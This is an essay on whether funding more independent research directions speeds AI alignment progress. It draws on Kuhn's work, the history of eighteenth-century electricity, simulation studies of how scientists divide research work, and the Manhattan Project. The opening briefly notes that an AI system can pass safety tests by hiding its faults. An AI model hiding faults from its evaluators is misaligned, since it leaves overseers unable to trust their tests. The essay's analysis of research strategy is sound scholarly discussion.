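# Do more independent research directions speed progress in AI alignment?

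## What the question asks

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), a press release on research funding, adds that the methods must keep preventing harmful behaviour as the systems become more capable. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, treats alignment as the technical core of AI safety, which also includes company procedures and government standards. He explains that the technical problem is unusual because most AI researchers set out to show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even when users provoke it or circumstances change. A system can also pass tests by hiding its faults.

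A research direction is a line of work with its own view of the problem and its own method, also called an agenda, bet, approach or programme. Alignment researchers disagree on how to state their problem and on what would count as a solution, and some conclude that the field should start many more directions at once. Others reply that new directions duplicate work, leave too little attention for each, and cannot shorten research whose steps have to come one after another.

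### Fields without a paradigm

People on both sides tend to call alignment pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers do not yet agree on what the problem is, which methods to use or what counts as a good answer. The word goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) defined a paradigm as an achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a research community accepts as the model for its further work. It has to be impressive enough to draw people away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do.

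Before Newton, no single view of light prevailed. One group thought light was particles coming off objects, another thought it was a change in the medium between the object and the eye, and a third explained it by something the eye sent out. Each school emphasized the observations its own theory handled best. Writers on optics could take nothing for granted, so each started again from the foundations, often writing as much to answer the other schools as to explain nature. Fields at this stage have no theory to separate the facts that matter from the rest, so researchers gather facts almost at random.

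According to Kuhn, competition between schools usually ends when one of them wins. Its theory has to look better than its competitors, though it never explains everything. Researchers then stop re-arguing the fundamentals and take up narrow, detailed, expensive work, which Kuhn called normal science. He also saw this change in early electrical research, where many schools gave way to one theory, and he quoted Francis Bacon on it: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, schools in the earlier period put so much effort into arguing with each other that even a single school finds it hard to advance.

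Kuhn's account partly supports each side of the alignment dispute. Newton drew on concepts and techniques from all the rival schools, and a field with only one school might have had the wrong one. But the efficient, cumulative work began after the rivalry ended. Kuhn's description of how sciences developed does not settle how many schools a young field should have.

Alignment fits the description fairly well. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short definition from a group that studies the theory of agents, notes that researchers have no generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods, although they agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that need explaining. Alignment also has a difficulty that early optics did not, because many of its researchers worry most about systems more capable than any they can study today. A present-day experiment may therefore not decide between two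 directions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that the usual approach of making mistakes and correcting them is unsafe here, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system before anyone catches the error.

The label "pre-paradigmatic" may not fit every part of the field. Lee Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argues that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, already has a paradigm. Sharkey, who calls the argument "vague and handwavy", thinks the subfield has gone through two waves of work within that paradigm and has recently entered a crisis, Kuhn's word for a widespread loss of confidence in an existing paradigm.

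Alignment as a whole may never have a single paradigm. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) identify three ideals that people call alignment: systems that reliably do the task they get, systems that do not worsen harmful trends in society, and systems that do not take control away from humans. These ideals can conflict. For example, training a language model to state fewer falsehoods helps people who worry about misinformation, but it may trouble people who worry about a takeover, because it makes the model more competent without making its aims safer. Jha and colleagues grant that some projects, such as filtering the training data, serve several ideals, but they call a single unifying ideal implausible.

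Jha and colleagues' argument seems stronger against a single goal than against a single paradigm. Bridge engineers, for example, balance the competing goals of strength and low cost, but they all use the same mechanics. If the argument is right, though, some directions in alignment address different problems, and counting them all as attempts at one problem overstates the chance of solving it.

Looking for a single paradigm now could also be a mistake. Researchers who agree early on one formulation may choose the wrong one, and a full theory of an underlying concept such as agency could take decades. When Kuhn described how a first paradigm turns a group into a profession, he set medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to meet an outside need. Alignment looks more like those fields than like a science such as optics.

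### When two directions are independent

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announces a grant for outside researchers, calls for independent teams that test diverse assumptions, in case today's dominant methods do not scale. Independent teams can still share assumptions, so the protection comes from the diversity of assumptions. If two separate laboratories both rely on human raters to recognise good behaviour, both will fail if the raters cannot recognise it. Two colleagues who share an office but start from different assumptions may not fail together.

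A shared failure occurs when several directions fail together because they rest on the same false assumption. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) work out how much shared failure matters when a developer stacks safety techniques on one system. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, they all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and 10 percent of the time if they coincide perfectly. Dung and Mai then check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from human raters, another AI system, or a weaker supervisor. By their analysis, five of the seven conditions make all three fail. Debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal states directly, clearly share only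 one such condition. Dung and Mai base these judgements on reasoning rather than experiment and call them exploratory.

The same arithmetic applies to research, with the odds reversed. Suppose each of ten directions has a 10 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. If they all succeed or fail together, it is 10 percent. Now suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 50 percent chance of being false. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of success if the assumption is true, and no chance if it is false. Each direction still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to about 45 percent, and adding more directions that share the assumption can't raise it above 50 percent.

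Shared assumptions are different from duplication, in which two or more groups do the same work, knowingly or not. Duplication adds little variety, but it can serve as a check, and alignment seems short of checks. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Because he coded so few papers, and did so alone, the sample suggests at most that such checking is uncommon.

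### What "accelerate" can mean

More directions might shorten the expected time to the first success, raise the chance of a success before some deadline, or lead to a better solution in the end. They can improve one of these without improving the others, as a toy example shows. Suppose that every direction would eventually succeed, that each takes between 10 and 30 years with all lengths equally likely, and that the lengths are independent. A single direction then takes 20 years on average. The finishing times of n directions divide the 20-year range into n + 1 gaps of equal average size, so the expected wait for the first success is 10 + 20/(n + 1) years, which is 14 years for four directions and 12 for nine.

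The effect on the chance of meeting a deadline can be much larger, or zero. The chance of a success by year 12 is 10 percent with one direction and about 61 percent with nine. By year 9 it is zero, however many directions there are. The ten-year minimum represents serial work, in which each step needs the result of the step before. Parallel work is work that different people can do at the same time. People who expect dangerous systems soon therefore have reason to care more about the length of the minimum than about the average wait.

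In the example, the first direction to finish isn't necessarily the best one. A community that adopts whatever succeeds first may settle for a poor solution, and in alignment a method that works only on today's systems could be worse than one that arrives late. Transient diversity is a compromise in which the community tests rival options long enough to judge them and then converges.

So far each extra direction has come with extra people. Suppose instead that twelve researchers work on one direction with an expected length of 20 years, and a funder divides them into four groups of three, each with its own direction. The result depends on how well the researchers' efforts add up, which the alignment researcher Nate Soares calls stacking. He thinks his colleagues' efforts mostly don't stack. If efforts stack perfectly, four times the people finish in a quarter of the time, so each small group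 needs four times as long as the twelve would, and the expected wait for the first success rises from 20 years to 56. If efforts don't stack at all, three people finish as soon as twelve would, and the wait falls to 14 years. Dividing the researchers shortens the wait as long as it lengthens each group's expected time by less than about 43 percent.

Adding people avoids that loss, but it is harder than it looks to distinguish adding people from dividing the existing ones among more directions. OpenAI describes its grant as an addition that lets an existing fund pay for more projects that reviewers have already approved. The money is new, but some of the researchers may have left other alignment work to do the projects, and to that extent the grant also divides people.

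### Trying something new or pressing on

Supporters of more directions argue that nobody knows which assumptions are right, so a field that tests more of them is more likely to test the right one in time. Critics answer that many of the new groups will duplicate existing work. They also expect each idea to get less scrutiny, mentoring or follow-up when there are more ideas. They point out that extra groups cannot shorten work that has to be done in sequence, and they suspect that many directions that look different would fail for the same reason.

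Much of this question is a choice between exploration, which means trying options of unknown value, and exploitation, which means working on the option that now looks best. Suppose an established direction yields 4 units of progress a year. A new direction has a one in four chance of yielding 10 units a year and otherwise yields nothing, and one year of work shows which. With one year left, the established direction is better, because the new one yields 2.5 units on average. With ten years left, it is better to try the new one first. If it succeeds, it yields 100 units over the ten years. If it fails, the researcher returns to the established direction for the remaining nine years and gets 36 units. The average is 52 units, compared with 40 for never trying the new direction.

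The two plans are equally good when two years remain. If the trial takes k years instead of one, exploring is the better plan only when more than 2k years remain, so a direction that needs a five-year trial is worth trying with eleven years left but not with nine. The calculation also assumes that the trial shows whether the direction is good. If it doesn't, the researcher never learns when to switch, and the new direction is worth 2.5 a year however long it runs. This may be the most doubtful assumption for alignment, where feedback is weak.

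### Which cases people remember

People who argue about how to organise research mostly cite historical successes, such as the theory of electricity, the atomic bomb and the discovery that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. These cases are famous because they succeeded. Nobody can tell from successes alone whether the number of research directions made the difference, because failed efforts may have had just as many.

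Pursuing many research directions at once has sometimes failed. From the mid-1980s, researchers tried many designs for an HIV vaccine, often in parallel, and four decades later none had reached general use. Concentrating on one direction has sometimes failed too. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for artificial intelligence around logic programming, in which a program consists of facts and rules of inference. The engineers built working machines, but ordinary processors improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted the specialized ones.

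Soon after building the atomic bomb, the United States government spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft. As with the bomb, it funded more than one approach, with General Electric and Pratt & Whitney developing rival ways to carry heat from the reactor to the engines. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961, after fifteen years, and by then no aircraft had flown on nuclear power.

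## Electricity before Franklin: many schools and no shared foundations

Kuhn's fullest example of a field without a paradigm is the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. He writes in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. Most of the experimenters read each other's work, and all of them drew on the idea that nature works through the mechanical motion of particles, but their theories had little else in common.

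In the first decade of the eighteenth century, Francis Hauksbee, who performed experiments for the Royal Society in London, spun glass vessels on a machine and rubbed them with his hand. He found that a vessel with the air pumped out would glow when he held it near another one that was spinning. *Progress in Electricity from Gilbert and von Guericke to Franklin*, a chapter of an older general history, says his demonstrations attracted wide attention but no great advance followed for about 25 years. Then in 1729 Stephen Gray, a pensioner at a London almshouse, discovered conduction. Electricity would travel from a rubbed glass tube along hundreds of feet of thread if he hung the thread from silk.

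In Paris a few years later, Charles Du Fay watched a piece of gold leaf fly to a rubbed glass tube, touch it and fly away. But rubbed resin attracted the leaf that the glass had just repelled. He concluded that there were two electricities, and that each repelled its own kind and attracted the other. His former assistant Jean-Antoine Nollet thought instead that a single kind of matter streamed out of an electrified body while more of it streamed in from the surroundings, and that the stronger stream carried light objects with it.

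Kuhn groups the "electricians", as they called themselves, by the effects they considered fundamental. Some started from attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction for as long as they could. Surprisingly few considered repulsion as basic as attraction, and they too could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. Others started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors, but they had trouble explaining many attractions and repulsions.

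### The Leyden jar

Several electricians who believed electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. This led to the Leyden jar, which two experimenters invented independently, one in Pomerania and one in the Dutch city of Leiden. Linda Hall Library's *William Watson* (2017) dates the invention to 1745. The early Leyden jar was a glass jar of water with a wire through the neck. The experimenter held the jar in one hand, charged the wire with an electrical machine, and then touched the wire with the other hand and got a violent shock. Watson, who introduced the jar to the Royal Society, used it to send electricity along a wire across the Thames.

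The Leyden jar was hard to explain. Electricians had learned to put an object on an insulating stand before electrifying it, so that the electricity could not leak away. But the jar charged properly only if its outer surface was connected to the ground, for example through the experimenter's hand. Nollet had a further problem because he believed that electrical matter could pass through glass, so it should have escaped through the jar into the hand.

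Benjamin Franklin, then a printer in Philadelphia, solved the problem by tracking the gains and losses of a single electrical fluid. He assumed that every body normally contains a certain amount of this fluid, so that a body with too much is positive and a body with too little is negative. He also assumed that the fluid cannot cross glass, but its repulsion can. If a machine pushes an extra amount q into the water, it repels an equal amount from the outer surface, which escapes through the hand to the ground. The inside now has +q and the outside −q, so the jar contains no more fluid than before. If the jar is on an insulating stand, the fluid outside can't leave, so hardly any can enter. The shock comes when the surplus rushes through the experimenter's body to the side that lacks it.

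Kuhn considers this explanation the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. The theory also dealt about equally well with nearly all the known effects of attraction, repulsion and conduction, which no earlier theory had done. Franklin's fame helped too, especially after French experimenters followed his suggestion in 1752 and drew sparks from an iron rod during a thunderstorm. However, Franklin could not explain why two negatively charged bodies, which both lacked fluid, repelled each other.

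### What the schools contributed and what they cost

The winning theory came from the school that explained attraction and repulsion poorly. A patron who kept only the theory that explained the most in 1740 could easily have dropped it. Kuhn doubts that anyone exploring at random would have invented the Leyden jar. People invented it because they took the idea of a fluid seriously enough to act on it, despite all it failed to explain. This is the best evidence in this history for having several schools, though it also supports letting each school hold stubbornly to its theory.

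The schools also left a poor record of the facts. Chaff that flies to a rubbed glass rod bounces off again, but almost none of the early descriptions of electricity mention this, because the bounce seemed mechanical. Du Fay later made the effect central. Electricians stopped arguing about foundations only after most of them had accepted Franklin's theory, and they then built special equipment to study selected effects in far more detail.

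It is hard to tell how much the rivalry slowed research. *Progress in Electricity* suggests that progress in the decades after Hauksbee may instead have been slow because Newton's work kept scientists busy with other subjects. If so, electricity had too few researchers for a while, regardless of how many schools there were.

Historians have changed their understanding of the episode considerably since Kuhn wrote, according to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), a review in the journal *Endeavour*. For example, the invention of the Leyden jar owed more to luck than Kuhn allowed. The theory that electricity was a fluid gave people a reason to try putting it in a bottle. In Leiden, the first person to feel the shock was Andreas Cunaeus, a lawyer who had seen electrified water at a professor's laboratory and tried the experiment himself. It worked because he mistakenly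 held the jar in his hand, which no trained electrician would have done.

Franklin's theory also had to be revised. In 1759 Franz Aepinus, working in St Petersburg, explained why negative bodies repel each other by assuming that the particles of ordinary matter do too. He replaced streams of electrical matter with forces acting at a distance, which Charles-Augustin de Coulomb measured in the 1780s. So the theory that electricians eventually shared was not quite Franklin's. Kuhn called it an "unfortunate simplification" to name such an episode after one person.

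The period before Franklin may also have been less chaotic than Kuhn's description implies. Kuhn notes that Nollet was the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, and quotes Franklin's remark that Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, except for one pupil. Franklin was not a neutral witness, but if Nollet did have such a following, Franklin's victory on the Continent looks more like one established theory replacing another than like order emerging from confusion. That would make electricity a weaker precedent for a field such as alignment, which has not yet had a dominant school.

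### Keeping rivals after one has won

Electricians kept disagreeing after Franklin. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and electricians argued about the number for many years. They soon decided that no experiment could distinguish the two theories, and both camps went on using the same methods and results. Kuhn takes this as a sign of how well a shared achievement unites a profession. It also shows that a field can keep two theories with little harm, at least when their supporters agree on nearly everything they do in the laboratory.

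The philosopher Paul Feyerabend wanted much deeper rivalry than that. He read a draft of Kuhn's book in about 1961 and objected in long letters, which Chang (2024) examines in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*. Feyerabend argued that some tests of a theory exist only because somebody has developed an alternative. His example was Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He thought physicists who studied heat without reference to molecules would not have found a problem for their theory there. They needed a rival theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules, to make a prediction that an experiment could check. Kuhn believed that a community that works out one paradigm in enough detail will find its failures anyway. Feyerabend replied that it will find them only in certain directions.

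Chang thinks the details of the Brownian case are open to dispute but the general point is plausible. As a compromise, he proposes letting each group be as single-minded as Kuhn wanted, while the field keeps several groups and encourages them to interact. In earlier work he separated two kinds of benefit from having several groups. Merely tolerating rivals provides insurance in case the leading system fails, and the rivals may serve purposes that it serves badly, which is why astronomers still use classical mechanics to calculate the orbits of planets. Other benefits come only if the groups borrow from each other and test each other's claims. In *Presentist History for Pluralist Science* (2021), Chang adds that historians can recover good ideas from the losing side of old disputes and bring them back into use.

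Chang's argument seems right about the benefits of keeping rival schools, but maintaining them can take researchers away from other work. Symmer's supporters needed no separate instruments or training, but a school that kept developing Nollet's streams would have needed its own experimenters for decades, leaving fewer for the rest of a small field. The argument therefore better supports keeping a record of the losing theories, and a few people who understand them, than keeping every school at full size.

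### Scientists on a simulated landscape

Philosophers have used simulations to study whether having more schools speeds progress, since nobody can rerun the 1740s with fewer of them. The best-known attempt, *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009), represents a research topic as a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory, and neighbouring squares are similar approaches. The height of a square is the scientific significance of what a researcher would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and has no significance, except for two smooth hills. The simulated scientists start at random places on the flat part and know only what they have found themselves and what others have found on the eight squares around them.

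Weisberg and Muldoon gave them one of three rules:

- **Controls** ignore everyone else. They keep going while the ground rises, turn back when it falls, and occasionally try a new direction on the flat.
- **Followers** look for neighbouring squares that somebody has already visited and move to one that is higher than their own. If there is none, they try an unvisited square.
- **Mavericks** move to an unvisited square whenever they can, unless their last step took them downhill, in which case they go back and turn.

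Mavericks did far better than the others. Ten of them found both peaks in 99 percent of runs, taking 80 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both. Four hundred mavericks visited 90 percent of the valuable squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers stopped at 17 percent. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the group's coverage from 17 to 28 percent, but adding ten to 100 followers raised it by only 8 points. Weisberg and Muldoon reasoned that the mavericks' own discoveries could not explain a larger gain in the larger group, so the mavericks must have been helping followers who had got stuck. They concluded that a few mavericks among many followers would probably be the best mixture, since being a maverick presumably takes more resources.

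Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, tested the point about cost and found, contrary to his expectation, that a community of only mavericks usually did best, even when each maverick's move cost ten times as much as a follower's. A mixture of the two did better only when the budget was so small that the mavericks used it up after about 25 rounds.

The simulation leaves out disagreement about foundations, the difficulty that most concerned Kuhn. Its scientists all agree on how high each square is and measure the height perfectly on their first visit, so Weisberg and Muldoon describe them as doing normal science. Electricians before Franklin had no such agreement. Some thought conduction was central to electricity, while others preferred not to study conduction. Alignment researchers who disagree about what would count as a solution are in a similar position.

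### Errors in the simulation

Six years later, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, noticed that the reported controls were strangely slow. Ten simulated scientists who wandered at random until they hit a hill and then climbed it found both peaks in 249 rounds on average, while the controls had taken 6,075. Alexander and colleagues inspected the original program and found that controls on flat ground stood still 98 percent of the time.

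The followers had a worse problem. The program moved them to a visited square if it was *at least as high* as their own, but the published rule required it to be *higher*. A lone follower on flat ground would take one step, then step back because it had already visited the square behind it. It would keep moving between those two squares forever, so most of the 400 followers never searched.

Alexander and colleagues corrected both rules and ran the simulation again:

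| Rule | Ten scientists find both peaks, as Weisberg and Muldoon reported | The same, as Alexander and colleagues found | Valuable squares visited by 200 scientists in 500 rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 100% | 89% |
| Followers | 0% | 79% | 29% |
| Mavericks | 99% | 75% | 51% |

Scientists who paid no attention to each other now did best of the three. Mavericks also did worse than in the original paper, although neither coding error was in their rule, and their supposed help to followers disappeared. Alexander and colleagues counted the two types separately and found that 100 followers visited 23 percent of the valuable squares on their own and 21 percent when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks' own discoveries accounted for the entire gain.

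The landscape is still unrealistic after the program is corrected, and Alexander and colleagues also tried a more rugged kind. Each scientist holds N yes-or-no beliefs, and the value of each belief depends on K of the others. Scientists change one belief at a time and keep the change if the total value rises. In some runs, they also copy any change that has worked for someone else. When the values were random, copying made almost no difference. With 96 beliefs that each depended on eight others, scientists ended with an average value of 0.70 if they copied and 0.68 if they didn't. When similar combinations of beliefs had similar values, copying made progress about four times as fast. The landscape with two smooth hills is of this second kind, but researchers seldom know which kind they are exploring.

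They add that avoiding other people's work is risky if the work contains mistakes. If the first visitor to a peak wrongly reports that it is worthless, mavericks will stay away from it, perhaps for a very long time. This seems a serious concern for alignment, where published results rarely get an independent check.

### When a mixture helps

In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, also published in 2015, Thoma criticised the rules themselves. She pointed out that even on the original figures, a community made up only of mavericks beat every mixture, so the simulation never showed that a mixture was best. Followers also spent much of their time repeating other people's work, which earned nothing in the model and which real scientists have little reason to do. Her example is the economist John Hicks, who developed the ideas in Keynes's *General Theory* rather than repeating them. Real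 scientists, unlike those in the model, also know about work that isn't close to their own.

Thoma replaced mavericks with explorers, who look for the untried approach farthest from anyone else's, and followers with extractors, who look for the untried approach closest to the best discovery so far. Neither type deliberately repeats work. She also varied how far the scientists could see and move. When they were limited to neighbouring squares, explorers alone started fastest. A group of 40 explorers had found 15 percent of the total value after 50 rounds, while an even mixture had found 8 percent. But at ranges of three squares or more, mixtures did best. Their advantage grew with the range up to ten squares, the longest limited range she tried. At these ranges, extractors could notice a promising discovery some distance away and go to it.

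Mixed groups also gave more consistent results. At a range of ten squares, the share of value found after 150 rounds had a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points for groups of only extractors and 3.1 points for groups with 40 percent explorers. When scientists could see and reach the entire grid, a mixture still helped, but progress slowed again, apparently because the extractors all went to the higher hill and neglected the other one.

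So part of Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusion still holds, though not the general advantage of mavericks. A community can gain from having some people who look for new approaches and others who develop them, if the second group can find out about the new work and switch to it. Even this may hold only for difficult problems. *Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extended the landscape model and found no benefit from diversity or from learning from others when the problems were easy.

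In Thoma's model, each extractor also discovered more than four times as much value as each explorer at a range of ten squares, so a scientist who only wants to make important discoveries has good reason to let others explore. Thoma suggests that prestige and grants for novel research may keep enough people exploring.

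## The atomic bomb: several routes pursued at once

In the simulations, each scientist decides where to search. A government with a deadline can instead pay for several approaches and give each its own staff, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Economists have since the 1950s used the Manhattan Project to argue for parallel development, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011).

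A bomb needed material whose atoms would split in a fast chain reaction, and the two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to uranium-238, which makes up nearly all the rest, so engineers had to separate the two by their small difference in weight. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor, then called a pile. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium fairly easily, but in early 1942 nobody had built a working pile or isolated enough plutonium to weigh.

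In May 1942 James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's leaders, compared the ways of making these materials. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official report, lists five that Conant thought about equally likely to succeed:

- **Centrifuge:** spin uranium gas in a cylinder, so that the heavier atoms move outwards.
- **Gaseous diffusion:** pump the gas through a barrier full of microscopic holes, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily, and repeat this many times.
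- **Electromagnetic separation:** send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- **Graphite pile:** make plutonium in a reactor that uses graphite to slow the neutrons.
- **Heavy-water pile:** do the same with heavy water, which slows neutrons better but was very scarce.

Taking all five methods to production would cost about $500 million. Conant thought Germany might be ahead and warned that if the project dropped some of them, it might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

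### A changing favourite

The experts' favourite changed repeatedly, sometimes within weeks. These are some of the judgements that Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, records:

| Date | Who judged | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | American scientists and officials | The centrifuge is the best hope, and a sixth method, thermal diffusion, is not worth pursuing |
| July 1941 | British MAUD committee | Build a gaseous diffusion plant and nothing else |
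| May 1942 | American project leaders | There is no clear favourite, so push every method |
| Autumn 1942 | American project leaders | Electromagnetic separation is ahead, and perhaps deserves all the money |
| Mid-November 1942 | American project leaders | Drop the centrifuge, and rank gaseous diffusion below the pile and electromagnetic separation |
| Early December 1942 | A review committee under Warren Lewis | Put gaseous diffusion first and build only a small electromagnetic plant |
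| July 1944 | British scientists | Give up on gaseous diffusion and expand electromagnetic separation |

If the Americans had followed British advice in 1941, they would have had only a gaseous diffusion plant, which still lacked a workable barrier at the start of 1944. They kept the plant that year against British advice to abandon it. The Nuclear Museum calls it the most effective of the three plants that eventually enriched uranium for the bomb.

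The centrifuge was dropped because vibration kept breaking parts of the trial model. The idea was sound, though, and Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, notes that it later became the method poorer countries preferred. The heavy-water pile remained a backup, and the large plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, used graphite.

### Rival plants in a line

By early 1944 both big separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were in trouble. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, had leaking tanks and short circuits. By the end of February its second unit had made about 200 grams of material that was only 12 percent uranium-235. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant, still lacked its barrier.

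Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, had already decided in late summer 1943 to use the plants in sequence rather than have them compete. K-25 would enrich uranium to only about 50 percent, and Y-12 would finish the enrichment. In 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, suggested adding thermal diffusion as an earlier step. In this method, uranium in a liquid compound flows between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter atoms collect near the hot wall. This enriched the uranium only slightly, but it gave the other plants better material to start from.

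Groves ordered a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, with 2,142 columns. According to the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*, S-50 delivered its first product to Y-12 by the end of October 1944. In April 1945, when K-25 was working, S-50 began to supply K-25 instead. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 to roughly 1 percent, K-25 then raised it to about 20 percent, and Y-12 finally completed the enrichment.

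The methods could be combined because each plant took in uranium and produced more enriched uranium. They also suited different stages. Smyth explains that the early stages handle large quantities, so equipment size and power use matter most, while convenience matters more in the small final stages. Lenfle concludes that managers of parallel projects can combine approaches, add new ones and move resources between them, as well as pick a winner. He dates the change from competition to combination to a crisis in the summer of 1944, which seems oversimplified given what Groves had decided a year earlier.

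Thermal diffusion was available only because someone outside the bomb project had kept working on it. The project's advisers had considered the method several times and rejected it each time. Its inventor, Philip Abelson, had moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, and the Navy paid for his work because it wanted nuclear power for submarines. President Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb project, and Groves knew little about the Navy's research until Oppenheimer wrote to him. This may be the best evidence from the project that having more than one funder helps.

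### Implosion

Los Alamos also worked on more than one design for the bomb itself. The favoured design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer studied implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides. According to the US Department of Energy's online history, implosion had low priority because the gun seemed so simple, and Neddermeyer did his early tests in relative obscurity. His implosions were not symmetrical enough. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested squeezing the plutonium much faster, which would also reduce the amount needed, and Oppenheimer gave the work more support.

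In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. This plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, which had come from a particle accelerator. The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium stays in a reactor and absorbs another neutron. Each spontaneous split releases neutrons, which could start the chain reaction while the bomb's gun was still bringing two pieces of plutonium together. The bomb would then blow itself apart with little effect. No gun could bring the pieces together fast enough to prevent this, so the project gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July.

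This left the plutonium programme without a bomb design, while the uranium plants were still producing far too little. Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks and moved most of its resources to implosion. He also asked that the staff and equipment of the cancelled plutonium work stay available for the next month, so that the laboratory could restart it without losing more than a month if the measurements turned out to be wrong. A year later, on 16 July 1945, the implosion bomb worked in a test in the New Mexico desert.

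Without the small group, Los Alamos would have had to start on implosion in July 1944 with almost no experience of it. It is less clear that implosion gave the United States a bomb much sooner. In August 1944 Groves promised the Army a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. The uranium bomb was ready almost on time, and the United States dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Implosion mainly provided more bombs and a backup in case the uranium plants failed, though nobody could have known in 1942 which half of the project would turn out to be the backup.

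### Nelson's fighter aircraft

Richard Nelson was an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. His study *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended parallel projects when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system. RAND's description of the study adds that early work must be able to reduce the uncertainty substantially. In Nelson's plan, a funder starts several projects and drops the weaker ones as estimates improve. The Manhattan Project went much further by skipping most of the pilot plants and building several full-scale factories at once.

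Scherer retells an example that Nelson gave in 1961. The Air Force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. Each test has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor, and it will still work but costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months.

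With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100, or $90 million, and the expected time is 20 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50, or 58 months. With n prototypes, the Air Force has to finish a poor design only if all n are poor, which has a probability of 0.6ⁿ. The expected cost is therefore 50 + 10n + 50 × 0.6ⁿ million dollars, and the expected time is 40 + 30 × 0.6ⁿ months. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month that the Air Force has to wait:

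| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected months | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

Two prototypes are cheaper and faster than one, because the second often saves the Air Force from an expensive poor design. Three are best if each month of delay costs $1 million, and a fourth is worth building only if a month costs more than about $2.2 million. The expected time never falls below 40 months, however many prototypes are built, because testing and development have to happen one after the other. A 2023 dispute about alignment research also centres on a minimum of this kind.

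Scherer objects that Nelson compared parallel prototypes only with a single attempt. The Air Force could instead build one prototype at a time and finish the first good design. If it builds at most three and accepts the third whatever its test shows, the expected cost falls to $80.4 million, less than any of the parallel plans, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Building in sequence is better than building two prototypes in parallel if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars. The case for parallel work therefore depends on how much it matters to finish early, and it mattered a great deal in 1942, when Groves's colleagues believed they were racing Germany.

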